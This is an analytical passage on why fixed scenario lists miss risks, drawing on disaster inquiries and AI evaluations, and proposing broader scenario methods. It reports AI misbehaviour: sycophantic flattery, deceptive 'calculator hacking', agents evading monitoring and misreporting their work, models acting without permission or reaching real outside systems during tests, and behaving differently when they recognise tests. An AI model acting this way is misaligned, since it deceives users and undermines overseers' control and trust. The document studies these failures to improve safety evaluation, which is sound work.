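A stronger objection is that inquiries examine only failures. Suppose 100 agencies each prepare in detail for a few cases. In 90 of them, the emergency resembles one of those cases and the agency copes, so nobody investigates. Anyone who reads the inquiry reports on the other ten will find narrow planning in every one, even though it worked nine times out of ten. No American reactor has ever suffered the large pipe break that designers studied so closely. The designers may have overrated the risk, or studying it may have led them to build better pipes.

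The inquiries also knew the outcome when they looked back. Some of their evidence was written beforehand, so hindsight could not have shaped its content. In 2010, an official review of the UK's response to swine flu warned that people could mistake a worst-case scenario for a prediction. In 2013, the government's chief scientific adviser wrote to the prime minister that the national risk assessment did not consistently guide decisions about prevention. But the Covid-19 inquiry had more than 18,000 relevant documents to search, so it would probably have found an early warning of almost anything.

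Pigford, a member of the Three Mile Island commission, defended the industry in *Supplemental View* by stressing that experts had already known about, analysed and predicted this type of accident. He argued that it therefore gave no reason for new fears about reactors. He is right that experts had predicted it, but this is hardly reassuring because the prediction made so little difference.

Specific preparation can also help when the event matches it. MERS, a coronavirus disease like Covid-19, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015. The country then changed its laws so that health officials could trace contacts through phone and card records and approve new tests quickly. Taiwan set up a central command for epidemics after SARS, and on 31 December 2019 its officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan. By the end of 2020, Covid-19 had killed about 900 people in South Korea and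 fewer than ten in Taiwan, compared with more than 70,000 in the UK.

The pattern has exceptions. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, yet Covid-19 killed more than 15,000 there in 2020. New Zealand had no comparable SARS outbreak and an influenza plan much like the UK's, but it closed its borders early and had fewer than 30 deaths that year. Hong Kong, which SARS had hit hard, kept deaths very low for two years, until a more contagious variant killed about 9,000 people in early 2022, many of them old and unvaccinated. Geography and government decisions clearly mattered as well as plans.

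### How much did the scenarios cause?

Neither disaster had a single cause. The Kemeny Commission also blamed poor training, a control room where more than 100 alarms went off at once, and regulators preoccupied with licensing plants. It found that regulators could label a safety problem "generic" and then license a plant without solving it. Hallett also criticised an over-complicated system of institutions, public services that were already close to capacity, and advisers prone to groupthink. An organisation with faults like these might have failed with any set of scenarios, and the same faults may also explain why its set was so narrow.

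Two exercises suggest that the missing scenario was only part of the UK's problem. In February 2016, British officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice and raised questions about quarantine, contact tracing and protective equipment. In December 2019, South Korean experts worked through a hypothetical case of a family returning from China with an unknown pneumonia. Both countries had imagined a coronavirus outbreak in some detail. South Korea had the laws and laboratories to act on it within weeks, while the UK's rehearsal had not changed the national scenarios or produced a system that could trace contacts on a large scale.

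## What have planned AI evaluations caught and missed?

AI companies also prepare for cases they have chosen in advance by running planned evaluations on a new model before a major release. The model's later behaviour can show what the plan left out. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reduce a safety evaluation to one question: given a specific input, did the model do the right thing? Someone has to choose those inputs. The engineers add that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

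### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It began restoring the old version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

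In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained how the update had passed its checks.

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels to use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
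| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while, discouraged sycophancy in its published principles for model behaviour, and was studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the release process. The company had thought of the problem without preparing for it, as American officials had with suicide hijackings.

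The trial was misleading because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. A larger trial would have measured the same thing more precisely. OpenAI had also tested many of the update's changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company's early view was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

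The staff testers came closest to catching the problem. Their work was a form of open-ended testing, which the EU Code also requires, and it turned up something unexpected. OpenAI went with good quantitative results over a few people's unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight. Testers may well feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI did not say how often that happens. Feedback that a model seems "slightly off" is also as hard to act on as a one-line scenario. A tester who had written down a specific case, such as a user who wants to resign in a rage and asks the model's opinion, could have run it on the old and new versions and compared the answers.

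The case also fits poorly into the four risks that the EU Code specifies in advance. The nearest is harmful manipulation, but nobody at OpenAI meant to manipulate anyone, so a team looking for deliberate manipulation would probably not have examined the thumbs-up button.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI's tests stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model the company had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times reached for outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t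 Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision.

OpenAI already had names and tests for both problems. When it introduced the earlier GPT-6 Astra, it published results from a new set of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as people want it to, including whether it stays within what the user has authorised. OpenAI could say that GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse only because it had comparable results for the earlier model. Fixed tests allow this kind of comparison, which hands-on testing rarely does.

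The decision also fits OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o update, to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release. The company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

But this success shows only that the tests can catch problems that somebody expected. Zeff described a summer full of reports of AI systems misbehaving, so any tester would have had deception and unauthorised actions in mind. The tests might still miss a fault as unfamiliar in 2026 as sycophancy was in the 2025 release process. Outsiders also can't check how serious the faults were, since the public never used the model.

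### Testing on real requests

Evaluators can look beyond a fixed list of test cases by drawing new ones from real use. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a method that starts with past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. They delete the last answer, have a new model write its own, and use another AI model to grade the result. Because the scenarios come from users, they include odd details that an evaluator would not think to add.

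With this method, the researchers found a form of deception in GPT-5.1 that they called "calculator hacking". The model used its web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched the web. A training error had rewarded it for using the browser, whether or not the search was useful. The graders were looking for deception in general, but it is hard to imagine anyone writing this specific case in advance. The researchers probably needed both the broad category and realistic material to find it.

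OpenAI has since applied a similar idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), Astra triggered about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

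Outsiders can also study real use if they can get the records. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. The team looked for agents that evaded monitoring or exaggerated their success, and found severe cases of each in about 2% of sessions. In one case, an agent reported converting a set of software tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't convert.

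These methods work well for faults that happen often, but they can miss rare ones. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in a million tasks (an invented figure). A simulation of 54,000 tasks would have about a 5% chance of including at least one such case. If a company's agents carried out ten million tasks a month, about ten cases would occur each month.

Past use is also a poor guide to new uses. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI noted that many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common even a year earlier. A test built from the previous year's conversations would have contained fewer of these requests, which were the most important ones to test.

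### A model that questions other models

Automated auditing can test a model on requests that users have not yet made. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one AI model tests another. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "check whether the model will deceive a user to reach its goal". An "auditor" model then invents the details, playing the user and making up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. It can also go back and try a different approach. A third model reads the conversation and scores it for a range of worrying behaviours.

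With Petri, people supply breadth by writing many short instructions, and an automated auditor supplies the detail. In the first trial, Anthropic used 111 instructions to test 14 leading models.

In some of the trial's cases, a model acting as an agent inside a company came across apparent wrongdoing. Some models tried to report it to outsiders, sometimes even when the conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Researchers already knew that models might report wrongdoing, but the reaction to harmless cases surprised them. It suggested that the models were responding to a familiar kind of story more than to any actual harm. The researchers could see this only because they had included harmless cases for comparison.

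Petri can find unexpected behaviour in a situation that a person has chosen, but the choice of situation limits the search. An instruction to test whistleblowing would not have revealed calculator hacking. In January 2026, Anthropic released a second version of Petri with 70 new instructions. It also added measures to make the conversations more realistic, because models had become good at recognising tests.

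### When the model knows it is a test

In Anthropic's automated audits, investigators also look at what happens inside the model. Anthropic reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model apparently treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32%, 35% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collected these figures.

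The post's main criticism is that Anthropic published little about how the models' choices changed. This is fair, because the audits make a model look safer than it is if it behaves better when it suspects a test, and might make it look more dangerous if it plays along with an obviously fictional story.

Evidence from OpenAI suggests that evaluations can mislead in the less expected direction, by making models look less safe than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models, working as agents on long tasks, responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle in safety evaluations and in similar real situations. All six behaved worse in the evaluations.

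To find out why, Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told agents about the test. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong purpose substantially lowered it. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. For example, an agent that thinks the test is about finishing the task no matter what may see no reason to stop at a warning.

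This complicates the case for detail. Some details, such as the ordinary clutter of an office network, make a test scenario more realistic, while others hint at what the test is for. The hospital extortion scenario from earlier would be a poor test if the only file on the network were called "patient records". More detail of the right kind could help, but Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that evaluators should also check what the model infers about the test's purpose.

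### Accidents during the tests

Some of the most serious surprises of 2026 happened while companies were testing for something else. In four evaluations meant to measure hacking skills, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real computer systems. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. Claude was told in the instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

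In these cases, the model did roughly what the test required, but to real victims. The evaluators' scenario relied on the network being closed, and nobody had considered that this assumption could fail. The operators at Three Mile Island trusted the valve light in much the same way.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic found these events, some of them months after they happened. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 records of cyber evaluations in which the company believed Claude might have had internet access. The search found three incidents, which Anthropic announced on 30 July. In August, while collecting records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, staff noticed a set of records that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January.

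Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million records. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude examined the 9.2 million records it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but Claude examined only about 2% of the records, so the search could have missed incidents that the first scan didn't flag.

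The company could at least go back and search its records. Officials investigating a disaster usually have to rely on whatever people happened to write down, but an AI company can keep complete records and search them later for a danger nobody had thought of at the time. This makes an incomplete list of scenarios less dangerous, provided that the harm from a missed danger is small enough for the company to learn from it.

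A fifth incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a puzzle that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. This time the testers had deliberately left internet access on, as was their normal practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The test was designed to show whether the model could solve the puzzle, and a score that recorded only success or failure would have left out the more important finding, which was how the model tried to solve it.

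In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a further set of unintended actions in four categories, which included exploiting a basic software flaw, getting around restrictions on data, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

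In July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a form on a police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model's claim to have seen someone who matched a description. The police system marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

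Probably no list of AI risks included a model posing as a witness to a murder. But a slightly more general scenario, in which an agent submits a real form it should have left alone, would have covered it and suggested the simple precaution of blocking such forms during tests. A scenario can evidently be too detailed to be useful, and this one needed to specify only the action and its effect on the outside world, not the particular website.

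### Would the methods detect a higher risk?

These incidents were small enough to survive, and most were easy to recognise once someone looked. Companies also have to judge whether their methods would detect a model that is much more dangerous or hides its intentions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The section links a series of claims about the model, the company's knowledge of it and its safeguards. One claim is that harm from known misalignment is likely to be small. Another is that the model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. The company bases the second claim partly on experience with its earlier models and partly on its own alignment assessment.

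Another claim, which takes up about two pages, is that "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the pathways the company has considered cover enough of the risk. Everything else in the section depends on this claim, because a careful estimate of the wrong pathways would be little help in judging the danger. The company also lists several ways it could be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, or may have stronger hidden abilities.

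In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk from its models in July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

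This last doubt matters more than their agreement on the conclusion, because a reassuring report is much weaker evidence if the methods often miss dangerous models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that the company's methods wrongly clear 60% of dangerous models and correctly clear 95% of safe ones. If the methods clear the model, the chance that it is dangerous falls only to about 6.6%. If they missed only 5% of dangerous models, it would fall to about 0.6%.

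METR's reasons for agreeing may not hold for later models either. If a model is safe mostly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that argument weakens as models become more capable.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions. Nonpublic examples in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

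In November, METR reviewed the part of the report about AI speeding up AI research, this time with extensive access to private data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But it found it plausible that the models had already passed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning, which is useful only if people can tell when models have crossed it.

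### Passing the test without fixing the fault

Concrete test cases still appeal to companies. Anthropic's alignment researchers describe them as "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models". Once developers have an example of an agent altering records or hiding a code change, they can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. The 9/11 Commission saw the same advantage in working through a single attack step by step.

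Developers risk fixing the test case and leaving the underlying problem alone. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) showed how this can happen, using older Claude models that had misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits.

Training on material less like the test worked better. When the researchers trained a model to give people advice on ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though the advice cases were quite different from the test cases. Training on documents about how Anthropic wants Claude to act, and why, also helped, as did stories about AI systems that behave well.

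These experiments show that training a model on one kind of misuse can leave it unsafe in related cases. They don't show that detailed scenarios narrow the thinking of the people who write them. Suppose a company wrote the hospital extortion scenario, found that its model helped the criminals, and trained it to refuse in fifty similar cases. The model might then refuse to help extort hospitals but still help forge patient records. The company would see a better score on the risk it had described, and would notice the remaining problem only if it had tested the model on different cases kept out of the training.

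### What companies promise to look for

Some AI companies have published safety frameworks that explain how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. In December 2025, SaferAI, the organisation behind the cyber risk models described earlier, scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

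| Part of risk management | Median score | Score if a company adopted the best practice of its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Finding risks had the lowest median score, and most companies scored close to zero on the part that measured commitment to looking for unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks focus on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and don't set out a process for spotting new threats.

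Some frameworks are quite specific about the risks they cover. Meta's, from February 2025, listed threat scenarios such as an AI model breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help. xAI's, from later that year, named critical steps in making a biological weapon and aimed its safeguards at them. This detail makes the commitments easier to check and lets outsiders argue about whether the chosen steps are the right ones, but it doesn't cover dangers that aren't on the list.

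The scores are open to dispute because Stelling and colleagues measured the frameworks against a model of risk management that SaferAI had helped develop, largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and acknowledged that companies may do more or less than they promise. Their finding that many terms are vague is less open to dispute. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" leave the important decisions to the company.

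The December scores are out of date for at least OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies have since changed their documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to meet the requirements of the EU AI Act, but it still uses its older framework for its own approach. Anthropic revised its thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, and now publishes risk reports every three to six months. These changes do not necessarily mean that either company is searching more widely for risks.

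Companies already search more widely than their frameworks require. OpenAI tests new models on real conversations, and Anthropic has auditing tools that anyone can use. But a company with a near-zero score for unknown risks could stop such work without breaking a promise. California's SB-53 may even discourage companies from promising to do it, because the law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large AI developer violates its own framework. A company that commits to an open-ended search therefore takes on a legal risk that a company with a short, fixed list avoids.

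## How can a set of scenarios be both concrete and broad?

Several methods can help a company look beyond a short, fixed list of scenarios. Some help a team list possibilities systematically, some help it pick a varied few from a long list, and some start from the harm and work backwards. Most come from other fields, and hardly anyone has tested them on AI risks.

### Going through the model piece by piece

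Nuclear engineers can trace accident sequences because they have a list of the parts that might fail. An AI model has no such list. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a substitute, which sorts what an assessor should examine into four kinds of "aspect":

- capabilities, meaning what the model can do, such as planning;
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology or cyber-attacks;
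- affordances, meaning what the model's surroundings allow it to do, such as using the internet;
- impact domains, the areas of life where harm could occur, such as infrastructure or people's health.

Each kind divides into groups and then into individual aspects. The assessors write scenarios for every aspect, so they have to think about areas that nobody would have picked.

Assessors imagine each aspect of an AI system in turn at its highest plausible level, leaving everything else as it is. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent that can read patient records. An assessor who raises the agent's access to the maximum imagines that it can also change and delete records, and soon thinks of a scenario in which it locks staff out. If she instead raises its knowledge of hospital software, she may think of a criminal asking the agent where the backups are.

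She also considers whether a model causes harm by succeeding at something nobody wants or by failing at something people want. Ordinary tests mostly target the second kind, but Wisakanto and colleagues expect the first to do more damage. Both can happen at once, as when an agent skilfully completes its task without understanding that doctors need the records.

Deeper assessments also examine pairs of aspects, because two aspects may be tolerable separately but not together, such as expert knowledge of cyber-attacks and network access. The work grows quickly, since 20 aspects make 190 pairs. For combinations of three or more, the method relies on threats that people already know or happen to think of.

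Finally, the assessors trace pathways in both directions, following a capability step by step to a harm and a harm back to its possible causes. For example, they might start with a closed emergency department. A department needs records, staff, electricity, drugs and ambulances that go to the right place. Asking how AI could disrupt each of these might suggest thousands of convincing fake emergency calls, an idea that would not come from varying the extortion scenario.

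The SaferAI team chose depth over breadth in its cyber models, while Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately chose breadth. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their assessors place each scenario in broad bands of likelihood and severity, and the headline result for each group of aspects is its highest risk level. This prevents averaging from hiding a serious scenario. But ten separate pathways with the same moderate risk get the same headline result as one, although together they are about ten times as risky.

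The evidence for the method is thin. Experts who reviewed it liked the tracing in both directions. The accompanying workbook was still in its first user tests when the paper came out, and no study seems to have compared how many pathways teams find with and without the method. The study of Microsoft's threat categories also shows that a systematic procedure doesn't guarantee a complete list.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may fixate on the method's categories and examples. A team could reduce this problem by writing its own scenarios for an aspect before reading the supplied examples. Wisakanto and colleagues give no general rule for when to stop, but ask assessors to record why they think they have covered an aspect well enough.

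### Nine scenarios out of twenty-seven

A grid is a simpler way to list possibilities. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026, first published in 2023) sets out a table for hazards, with columns such as the source, trigger, users, means and assets at stake. Assessors go through every category and consider how the categories interact.

Take a small grid for attacks on health care, with three actors (amateur criminals, skilled criminals and an AI agent acting on its own), three targets (a hospital, a billing company that serves many hospitals, and an ambulance dispatch centre) and three means (breaking into a network, deceiving people, and abusing access that someone has already granted). This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. A team that can't work on all 27 could choose these nine:

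| | Hospital | Billing company | Ambulance dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur criminals | Break-in | Deception | Abuse of access |
| Skilled criminals | Deception | Abuse of access | Break-in |
| AI agent | Abuse of access | Break-in | Deception |

Each means appears once in every row and once in every column. The nine scenarios therefore pair each actor with each target, each actor with each means, and each target with each means. There are 27 such pairs and each scenario contains three, so at least nine scenarios are needed to include them all.

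Any two of the nine scenarios also differ in at least two of actor, target and means, so none is a minor variation on another. A team with time for only three could take the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which uses every actor, target and means exactly once.

As the grid grows, a smaller share of its combinations can cover every pair of values. For example, thirteen dimensions with three values each have about 1.6 million combinations, but 15 well-chosen ones contain every pair.

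Software testers have used this method for decades, and there is good evidence that it works for software. In 2004 Richard Kuhn, of the American standards institute NIST, and two colleagues studied failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Depending on the system, one factor or a combination of two triggered between 70% and 97% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six. Testing every pair of values would therefore have triggered most of the failures.

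Harm from AI may be different. The hospital extortion scenario depends on six conditions that all have to hold, so a set that covers every pair could easily miss it. The nine scenarios above leave out amateurs who deceive a hospital, as in the case of the forged patient records. They include skilled criminals who deceive a hospital, and a team working through that scenario would probably think of forgery. But the team might not notice that the model makes forgery easy enough for amateurs.

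Grids of realistic size also take a lot of work to cover. SaferAI's grid of attackers, sectors and attack types had 560 combinations. Covering every pair would take at least 112 scenarios, because 16 sectors and 7 attack types alone make 112 pairs. SaferAI modelled nine. Even if a team dropped the absurd combinations, nobody could model the rest in full at up to a month each, but one person could write a line about each in a week or two.

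### The missing dimension

A grid contains only the dimensions that somebody thought of. The eighteen British energy scenarios had no dimension for privatisation, so covering the same grid more thoroughly would not have helped.

The same thing happens with AI. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) compares 15 categories of risk from AI agents in the workplace with ten established classifications of AI risk. Nine of the ten fully covered discriminatory outcomes and seven covered physical risks. Coverage was much weaker for organisational risks and for risks from how agents carry out tasks. A grid built from these classifications would have many rows for bias and few for agents taking unauthorised actions. The comparison was meant to show that a new classification was needed, so the researchers had a reason to find gaps, but the pattern is plausible because most classifications predate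 the wide use of agents.

Some missing dimensions are easy to add. The EU Code says risk assessment should account for the software around a model and the computing resources available to it, as far as a company can reasonably foresee them. A grid with columns only for actors, targets and means has no place for either. Adding a column for what the model is connected to might have led Anthropic's testers to consider what would happen if a supposedly closed network were open.

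A team can look for missing dimensions by taking incidents that surprised people and trying to place them in its grid. If an incident doesn't fit any cell, or fits only by stretching the meaning of a word, the grid probably needs another dimension. This works only for surprises that have already happened.

### Choosing scenarios that matter

A varied set of scenarios may still be a poor one, since irrelevance can be what makes a scenario different from the others. In 2016, Henrik Carlsen, Robert Lempert and two colleagues proposed a way to combine variety with relevance. They started with many computer-generated futures for infrastructure in three African river basins, and looked for a small, diverse set that included the conditions under which the infrastructure plans would fail. They added the criteria one at a time, so that anyone could see how each one changed the selection.

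Their work built on scenario discovery, which Benjamin Bryant and Lempert described in 2010. An analyst runs a model thousands of times with different inputs, marks the runs that turn out badly, and uses an algorithm to find what those runs have in common, instead of writing scenarios first and then estimating their results. Bryant and Lempert applied the method to a proposal for renewable sources to supply a quarter of American electricity and motor fuel by 2025, looking for conditions that would make it expensive.

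In an example with invented numbers, an analyst runs the hospital model 1,000 times, varying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the cost per attack. In 100 runs, the yearly damage exceeds the company's limit. The algorithm finds that 60 of these bad runs have two things in common: the gangs make more than 40 attempts a year, and they usually lock the records unnoticed. Only 20 harmless runs meet both conditions. This description covers 60% of the bad runs, and 75% of the runs that fit it are bad. The team can then write a scenario about gangs that attack often and that hospitals rarely catch in time. It needs at least one more scenario to cover the other 40 bad runs.

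With this method, the analyst doesn't have to guess which story matters, and the scenario contains only the details that make a difference. But the method needs a quantitative model, and such models exist for a few cyber risks and hardly at all for loss of control. It also can't find a danger the model has no input for.

### Starting from the disaster

A premortem can be done without a formal model. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in 2007 as a check on business plans. The leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has already failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading them out. For an AI model, the team could imagine that, a year after release, the model has contributed to a disaster that none of the scenarios in the risk report describes.

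Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. The study supports a weaker claim, because it measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct. People who were told an outcome was certain gave more reasons for it, and more of the reasons described specific events. Whether the outcome was certain mattered more than whether it was in the past or the future.

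A longer list of reasons still has some value for finding scenarios, since a team wants many specific ideas and can discard the bad ones later. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, people assessed a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who listed its strengths and weaknesses. Safety teams usually need to be less confident, though the experiment could not show whether the drop was justified.

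Premortems can also make people overestimate risks, because imagining an event tends to make it seem more likely. Someone other than the participants should therefore estimate the probabilities afterwards. Having team members write alone before anyone speaks broadens the list only if they write different things.

Banks use a more quantitative version, the reverse stress test. In an ordinary stress test, a bank starts from a scenario, such as a recession, and calculates its losses. In a reverse stress test, it starts from losses large enough to ruin it and works out what could cause them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, criticised banks for testing themselves mainly against mild shocks and recommended reverse stress tests. British regulators soon required them.

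The invented hospital figures show how the method works. Gangs make 20 attempts a year, a tenth succeed, and each success costs 3 million euros, for a total of 6 million. Suppose the company's limit is 20 million. The total reaches the limit if one of these things happens:

- The number of attempts rises from 20 to 67.
- The chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 10% to 33%.
- The cost of a successful attack rises from 3 million to 10 million euros.

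Each of these suggests a different scenario and different evidence to look for. The calculation also rules out scenarios in which AI only helps gangs to lock the records unnoticed, because even perfect stealth would raise the chance of success to just 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 25%, and the damage to 15 million. A company that had planned to test only stealth would learn that it should also test how many attacks one gang can run at once.

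Many different events can cause the same loss, and reverse stress testing gives people no way to know when they have found them all. Banks can at least check their answers against past bank failures. There is little public evidence on whether reverse stress tests have prevented any failures, partly because banks rarely publish the results.

### Many short scenarios and a few long ones

All these methods produce more scenarios than anyone can develop in full. A company can write many one-line scenarios, develop some of them into pathways with steps and conditions, and build full risk models for a few. The table shows how a team might divide 100 working days among these levels of detail. The numbers are invented, except for the time a full model takes, which is a rough estimate based on SaferAI's experience.

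| Work | Amount | Days |
|---|---|---|
| One-line scenarios, half an hour each | 128 | 8 |
| Pathways, two days each | 12 | 24 |
| Full risk models, 20 days each | 2 | 40 |
| Open-ended testing | | 20 |
| Estimate for everything else, and outside review | | 8 |

The team could instead spend all 100 days building five full models. Under this plan it builds only two, which leaves time to make a long list, develop a dozen testable pathways and spend 20 days looking for surprises.

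The most important decision is which one-line scenarios to develop. If the team picks the ones that seem likeliest, it will favour familiar attacks, and writing the long list will have been of little use. It could reserve some of the 12 places for the most severe scenarios and some for those most unlike the rest. It could also pick two or three of the rejected scenarios at random, as a check on its judgement. If a fifth of the rejected scenarios were serious, three random picks would have about an even chance of including one. If only a few in a hundred were serious, three picks would usually include none of them.

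*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) splits a risk in two if assessing it would need two different test methods, and merges risks that people would always test together. This rule produced 70 categories, and the number changes as practice changes. Applied to scenarios, the rule would merge the ten versions of the hospital attack and separate break-ins from forgery. It works less well for dangers that nobody yet knows how to test, so those scenarios should stay on the list anyway.

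Automated audits make the one-line scenarios in a set more useful than they used to be, because a team can get a rough first result for scenarios it has no time to develop. These results are a good way to choose among the scenarios, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof of safety.

Open-ended testing needs its own share of the budget because it is the easiest part to cut. Its results are uncertain, while there always seems to be more work to do on a half-finished risk model. METR's early example of a company's safety framework had a separate chapter on open-ended testing, with sections on exploratory evaluation, open-ended red-teaming and what to do with the findings. The table of contents of the November 2025 version lists no such chapter. There is no good evidence for any particular share. The 20% in the table is a guess, but if a company writes down its own guess, others can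 hold it to that share, and it can change the share when it sees what the testing finds.

The last row includes the catch-all estimate, which people tend to set too low. A company can ground this estimate by checking last year's list against what happened. Suppose it reviews 40 incidents from the past year, its own and other companies', and finds that 30 match a scenario on the list it wrote before the year began and 10 don't. If the listed scenarios have an expected damage of 9 million euros a year, a proportionate allowance for unlisted ones is another 3 million.

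This method is crude because it assumes that unlisted events do as much damage on average as listed ones, and that recent small incidents are a guide to rare large ones. A vague enough list would also match every incident and reduce the allowance to zero, so someone who did not write the list should do the matching. But even a crude figure fills in the line that the Code allows companies to leave out.

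### Fitting this into a Model Report

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the point of view of an imaginary AI developer, shows how a company might apply the EU Code. METR says it does not consider the document state of the art. Under the framework, the company develops scenarios for each risk and combines them with test results to estimate probability and severity. The company already tests in two layers, starting with automated screening and moving to more intensive tests if something looks worrying.

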